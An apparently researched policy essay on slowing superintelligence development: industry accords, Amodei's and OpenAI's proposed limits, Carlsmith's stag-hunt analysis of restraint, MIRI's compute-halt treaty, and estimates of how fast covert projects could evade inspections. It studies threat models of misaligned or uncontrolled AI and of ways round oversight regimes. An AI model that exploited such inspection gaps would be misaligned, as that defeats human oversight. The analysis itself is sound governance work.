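President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. An auditor might find dangers that a company would prefer not to see, but none of these measures makes a company slow down.

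### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed limits that would bind competitors as well as themselves. Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and the overall pace of development. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. A law like this would cover work inside a company, which fines and market bans largely miss, as well as the products it sells.

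OpenAI's plan relies on developers agreeing to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. To measure progress toward the limits, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. But its chief scientist admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the figures that OpenAI calculates with its own code. The plan also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Companies would therefore have little assurance that their rivals were keeping their promises, and the plan might raise antitrust questions that a law would avoid.

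Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The legal wait would be four to six times as long, which gives an unusually direct comparison between what a company will do alone and what it would accept under a rule.

A company typically holds first place for seven weeks, so it could easily wait 14 days without losing its position, but if it alone waited 60 to 90 days, it could expect to lose it. If every American developer had to wait, even 90 days would be shorter than their average lead of seven months over Chinese developers.

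But the wait would apply to each major advance. If Chinese developers kept up their pace and American developers could do no other useful work during the waits, two 90-day waits would use up six months of the Americans' seven-month lead, and a third would put them behind.

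## Whether an agreement between states could last long enough

American developers would lose their lead through repeated waits only because Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait too. An agreement between the two governments could require developers in both countries to wait. But it would help a slow, safe design only if both governments preferred keeping the agreement to breaking it, and if it lasted until the design was ready.

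### Whether each country would want to cheat

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, examines these incentives in a 2026 essay on capability restraint, which means slowing or limiting AI development so that safety work can catch up. He thinks the common description of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma can make the problem look harder than it is, because a country that rushes while its rival holds back may cause a catastrophe that otherwise would not have happened.

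In his example, a country believes there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. To see what the country should do, let its own victory be worth 1, its rival's victory *v* and extinction 0. If neither rushes and people survive, the result is halfway between the two victories, worth (1 + *v*)/2. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The country's expected payoffs are:

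| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.45(1 + *v*) | 0.4*v* |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2*v* |

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, unless it prefers the rival's victory to its own. If the rival holds back, the country should hold back as long as 0.45(1 + *v*) is more than 0.5, or *v* is above about 0.11. A country that considers its rival's victory even an eighth as good as its own therefore has no reason to cheat on a rival that is keeping its word. If both countries value the other's victory this much, the game is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both rush.

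Below 0.11, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by rushing although both would prefer that neither did. But if *v* is below −0.8, meaning that each country considers the other's victory almost as bad as its own would be good, both prefer the race to an agreement.

The threshold of 0.11 depends on how dangerous each country thinks its own project is. If a country puts the risk of building superintelligence first at 20% instead of 50%, holding back is worthwhile only if *v* is above 0.78. If it puts the risk at 10%, the same as under restraint, it will rush whenever it prefers its own victory at all. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government may not even want an agreement if it doesn't believe in the danger.

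People who work on competitive designs could therefore weaken the countries' reason to avoid a race. Suppose they found a design that cut the risk of rushing from 50% to 20% but left the risk under restraint at 10%. A race would be much safer than before, but restraint would lower the risk by only 10 percentage points instead of 40.

Even in a stag hunt, a country needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. At *v* = 0.5, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will too. At *v* = 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Inspections that raised its confidence from 40% to 60% would change its decision in the first case but not in the second.

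Carlsmith warns that predictions of cheating can cause it. A government that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush, and the rival then has a reason to do the same. When officials predict that China would never keep an agreement, they also make an agreement less likely.

### Why it is easier within one country

Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation, though he calls himself "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". Governments exist to solve problems that companies can't solve by themselves, and they already restrict some dangerous research. Like Russell, he would make developers wait until a neutral third party had certified their systems as safe.

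A domestic regulator can check that AI systems are safe without taking over the industry. A company shows the regulator evidence that its next system is safe, the regulator keeps that evidence from competitors, and the companies go on competing. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft this way without building them.

Countries have no equivalent regulator above them. Suppose an American company asked an international body to approve a safe design, and the evidence it submitted revealed how its best algorithms worked. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, American officials would assume that the algorithms would leak. China would have the same worry about its own companies' algorithms. Any secret project could use leaked algorithms to catch up sooner, so approving a safe design could shorten the time the agreement had left.

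Countries could share all their algorithms openly, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage. They could instead stop AI development and approve no exceptions, which is easier to police but leaves no way to start using a safe design once somebody finds one. The two most detailed proposals for an agreement differ partly in which of these problems they accept.

### An agreement to go slowly

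Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would delay superintelligence by ten years but let AI development continue in the meantime. Readers discussing the announcement describe a world where AI improves mainly through more computing power, while governments hold back better algorithms.

The plan relies on openness to show what developers are doing. One reader quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, as proposing that research ideas be "totally transparent to the public". Outsiders could then check a developer's claim that its system was safe, and neither government would have to trust the other's account of its research. The leading country would have few algorithmic secrets to protect, but anyone running a secret project could also use the published research.

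Safety research continues on increasingly capable systems. One reader says the authors want to slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead of the rest, and that they expect the treaty to collapse eventually and the arms race to resume. If so, they hope to gain ten years before the collapse, and researchers would have to finish their most important work in that time.

A breakdown could be especially dangerous under Plan A because the data centers would still be there, giving developers far more computing power than when the deal began. Developers could also quickly adopt any algorithms that the governments had been holding back. A safe design that was good enough under the deal would have to compete again, against rivals improving faster than before.

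One participant in the discussion prefers to restrict computing power heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The authors also describe a stricter alternative, Plan S, which they say "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant describes Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

### An agreement to stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose an agreement that would put into practice the halt Barnett and Scher had recommended.

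A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing AI systems.

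Checking the limit depends on finding the chips:

1. Governments locate existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory.
2. Owners move any large group of chips into monitored facilities. The limit outside them is the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

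The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on their work. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done banned research. If a country broke the rules, the coalition would first apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disrupt the country's projects by whatever other means it chose.

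The agreement has no fixed end and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build more advanced systems.

Until then, alignment researchers could study existing models and small approved ones, and companies could develop narrow products such as self-driving cars. But nobody could train a general model large enough to test whether a safe design worked at high capability. So although the agreement would protect slow designs from competition, it would also prevent developers from building some of them. Microscope AI, for example, needs a powerful predictor, and training one would probably break the limit even if the predictor was perfectly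 safe.

### How quickly a secret project could catch up

An agreement that officially holds can still fail if a secret project catches up with the leading systems. That project would be the developer's closest rival outside the agreement, so the training test would use the time the project needed to catch up in place of the developer's lead. A safe method that took longer than that would be too slow, even if every government had signed.

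Suppose the agreement freezes the leading systems where they are, and a secret project has 1% of the computing power used to build them. The project can catch up once better algorithms let it do the same work with a hundredth of the computing power. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year and the project has a fraction *f* of the computing power, this takes log(1/*f*)/log(*g*) years.

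Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms have historically become three times as efficient each year. Carlsmith cites the same research for a similar figure, with the computing power needed halving every eight months. The uncertainty range is five to 14 months, which is equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. He adds that progress could be faster than in the past if AI systems do more of the research. The higher rates below are assumptions, included to show how much faster progress would matter.

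| Efficiency gain per year | Years to catch up with 10% of the computing power | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

At the historical rate, a secret project with 1% of the computing power would be far enough behind to leave time for a safe method that takes 18 months, or for the two extra years that Yudkowsky guessed a careful project might need. At 16 times a year, there would still be enough time for the 18-month method but not for the two extra years. At 60 times a year, there wouldn't be enough time for either.

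Better inspections also become less useful as research speeds up. Reducing the hidden computing power from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.1 years at the historical rate, but only about seven months if the yearly improvement is 60-fold. Inspectors may also take a long time to find a project. The violation of the CFC treaty went undetected for about six years, which is longer than any figure in the 1% column.

The times in the table are probably too short, however. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and a project with a hundredth as much of it would struggle to improve them at the historical pace. If an agreement also stopped most published research, the project would have fewer ideas to borrow. Halving the pace doubles every time in the table, so a project with 1% of the computing power would need 8.4 years.

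A secret project that matched the frozen systems would also need to do more work to build superintelligence. Nobody knows how much more, but the project could keep going with no inspectors to slow it down.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two countries would therefore gain much more time than an American law, but not enough for a design that takes a decade to develop.

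### Limiting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computing would fail without it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor groups of chips a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually consumers' computers.

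Sudden breakthroughs are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 7.2 times as efficient. At the historical rate of progress, a secret project would need 4.2 years to catch up, or 2.4 years if it also made one extra discovery of that size. A different way of building AI might need so little computing power that counting chips would no longer help.

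A commenter on the announcement of Plan A raised the same objection, arguing that researchers might publish an algorithm that could run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted restrictions on publishing such work, as governments have for nuclear weapons and radar. Another reader replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A third attributed about 90% of that progress to large amounts of computing power, but gave no evidence for the figure. If it is roughly right, governments could rely mainly on chip inspections to slow the research and leave publication mostly unrestricted.

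One of the project's members answered that secrecy also does harm, because if researchers can't publish, outsiders can't judge whether the approved systems are safe. They were open to stricter rules if there were enough political support and some way to limit the harm.

Keeping an efficient algorithm secret also wouldn't stop the governments that knew about it from using it. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the commenter proposed, both governments would learn about such an algorithm as soon as somebody found it. Either could then run it secretly without a large data center. The agreement would survive only if both believed that the system was too dangerous to use. That would require more trust than counting chips does, at the point when cheating was easiest.

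Carlsmith considers the difficulty of controlling algorithmic research one of the biggest reasons to doubt international restraint. He compares it with the difficulty of enforcing the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge secret program because there was no effective way to check compliance. He still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending system for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, but that the difficulty of controlling research may prevent a pause from lasting several decades.

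If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, they would become about 59,000 times as efficient during a ten-year agreement, so even a tiny secret project could overtake the systems frozen by the agreement. If research slowed to a third of that rate, a project with 1% of the computing power would need 12.6 years to catch up, which is long enough to protect a ten-year agreement but not a 25-year one.

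### How much time safety research needs

Whether a few years would be enough depends largely on who does the research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and that the best use of the time is to have AI systems do alignment research under careful supervision. He expects the first extra years to be the most valuable. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems for this research "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems might be unable to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might already be dangerous.

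An agreement that compute controls could plausibly sustain might last long enough if Carlsmith is right, but if Scher and colleagues are right, the world needs a much longer agreement and a way to control algorithms, which is much harder. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could continue if five years proved too short.

A third possibility is to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment themselves. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than ten years, since scientists would have to develop them and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. An agreement that controls only chips would not last that long, except at the slowest rates of algorithmic progress.

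Delay also does harm, because people go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. Carlsmith reports that Nick Bostrom, considering only the interests of people alive today, found that a pause of more than a few years was generally not worth it. Carlsmith puts people's average risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence ended both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks a yearly reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least a few years but perhaps not for decades.

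This argument is a reason not to wait for perfect proof. If an agreement had reduced the risk from 20% to 2%, and another year would reduce it by only 0.05 percentage points, stopping for that year would do more harm than good by Carlsmith's estimates. Scher and colleagues' conditions for lifting the restrictions could therefore be too strict, although a government would find it very hard to measure such a small change.

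Carlsmith prefers requiring approval at each new level of capability over a single pause. If secret projects were catching up, the approving body might have to accept a design sooner, with less certainty that it was safe. Competitiveness would still matter under this kind of agreement, but the competition would come from projects the inspectors had missed.

### Power, leads and sudden withdrawal

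An international agreement would need considerable power to stop AI development. Carlsmith worries that it might lead countries to combine their work in one project, or let a single country enforce the rules through military dominance. In either case, whoever decided which systems were safe might also control the most powerful ones. He suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving the arrangements an expiry date.

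Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is a greater threat to freedom. They think it would probably leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit abuse of the agreement through shared control, narrow powers and transparency. Their argument is persuasive if the race would go as they expect, but less so if nobody is about to build a superintelligence that can be controlled. Their executive council would also start with only the United States and China, which would give other countries little protection against the two of them.

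An agreement can also favor one member. Scher and colleagues admit that theirs would give up the American lead in AI. Carlsmith takes this drawback seriously because an authoritarian government could catch up during a pause and, if the pause then ended, might use AI to gain permanent power. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this drawback. In the stag hunt, a low *v* represents the same fear, and lowering *v* makes an agreement harder to keep.

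A country might also leave openly. Under MIRI's agreement the chips would still exist, so a country that expelled the inspectors might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, so that a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on good inspections and the will to enforce the rules. Carlsmith suggests building approved data centers in places that other countries could easily attack. This could deter withdrawal, but governments may not want to put their most valuable computers within reach of an enemy.

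Waiting until the danger is clearer would avoid some of these drawbacks if it turned out to be small. But Scher and colleagues point out that chips will spread in the meantime. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which would take much more intrusive inspections.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about limiting it. On the day of their September 2026 summit in Washington, President Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both official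 statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that for the channel to work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. California and the EU already require companies to report incidents, so mandatory reporting seems feasible. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

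In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could help more than the warning channel, because if both countries tested models in similar ways, each could more easily judge whether the other's developers were being careful.

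Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers only military use of AI and doesn't limit how quickly companies develop it, so it doesn't make a slower design easier to pursue.

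In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump rejected the kind of agreement that MIRI and the AI Futures Project want. He called AI "almost completely good" but with some bad elements, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A government with this view presumably puts the risk of building superintelligence first far below the 50% in Carlsmith's example. Given those beliefs, it could see rushing as the better choice even if China held back.

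The competition over chips has also intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead because he sees it as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. But chip controls give China a reason to build a supply chain that would be harder for inspectors to track.

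The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods resemble the first steps of the staged approach that Scher and colleagues recommend, which are transparency and confidence-building measures. Carlsmith argues that political support could change quickly as AI affects more people's lives, and both proposals are meant to be ready if it does. But a government that wanted a verified limit would first have to locate its chips and train inspectors, and neither country has announced that it will.

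Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump said Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They will also have tariffs to settle, since their trade truce ends on 10 January, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.
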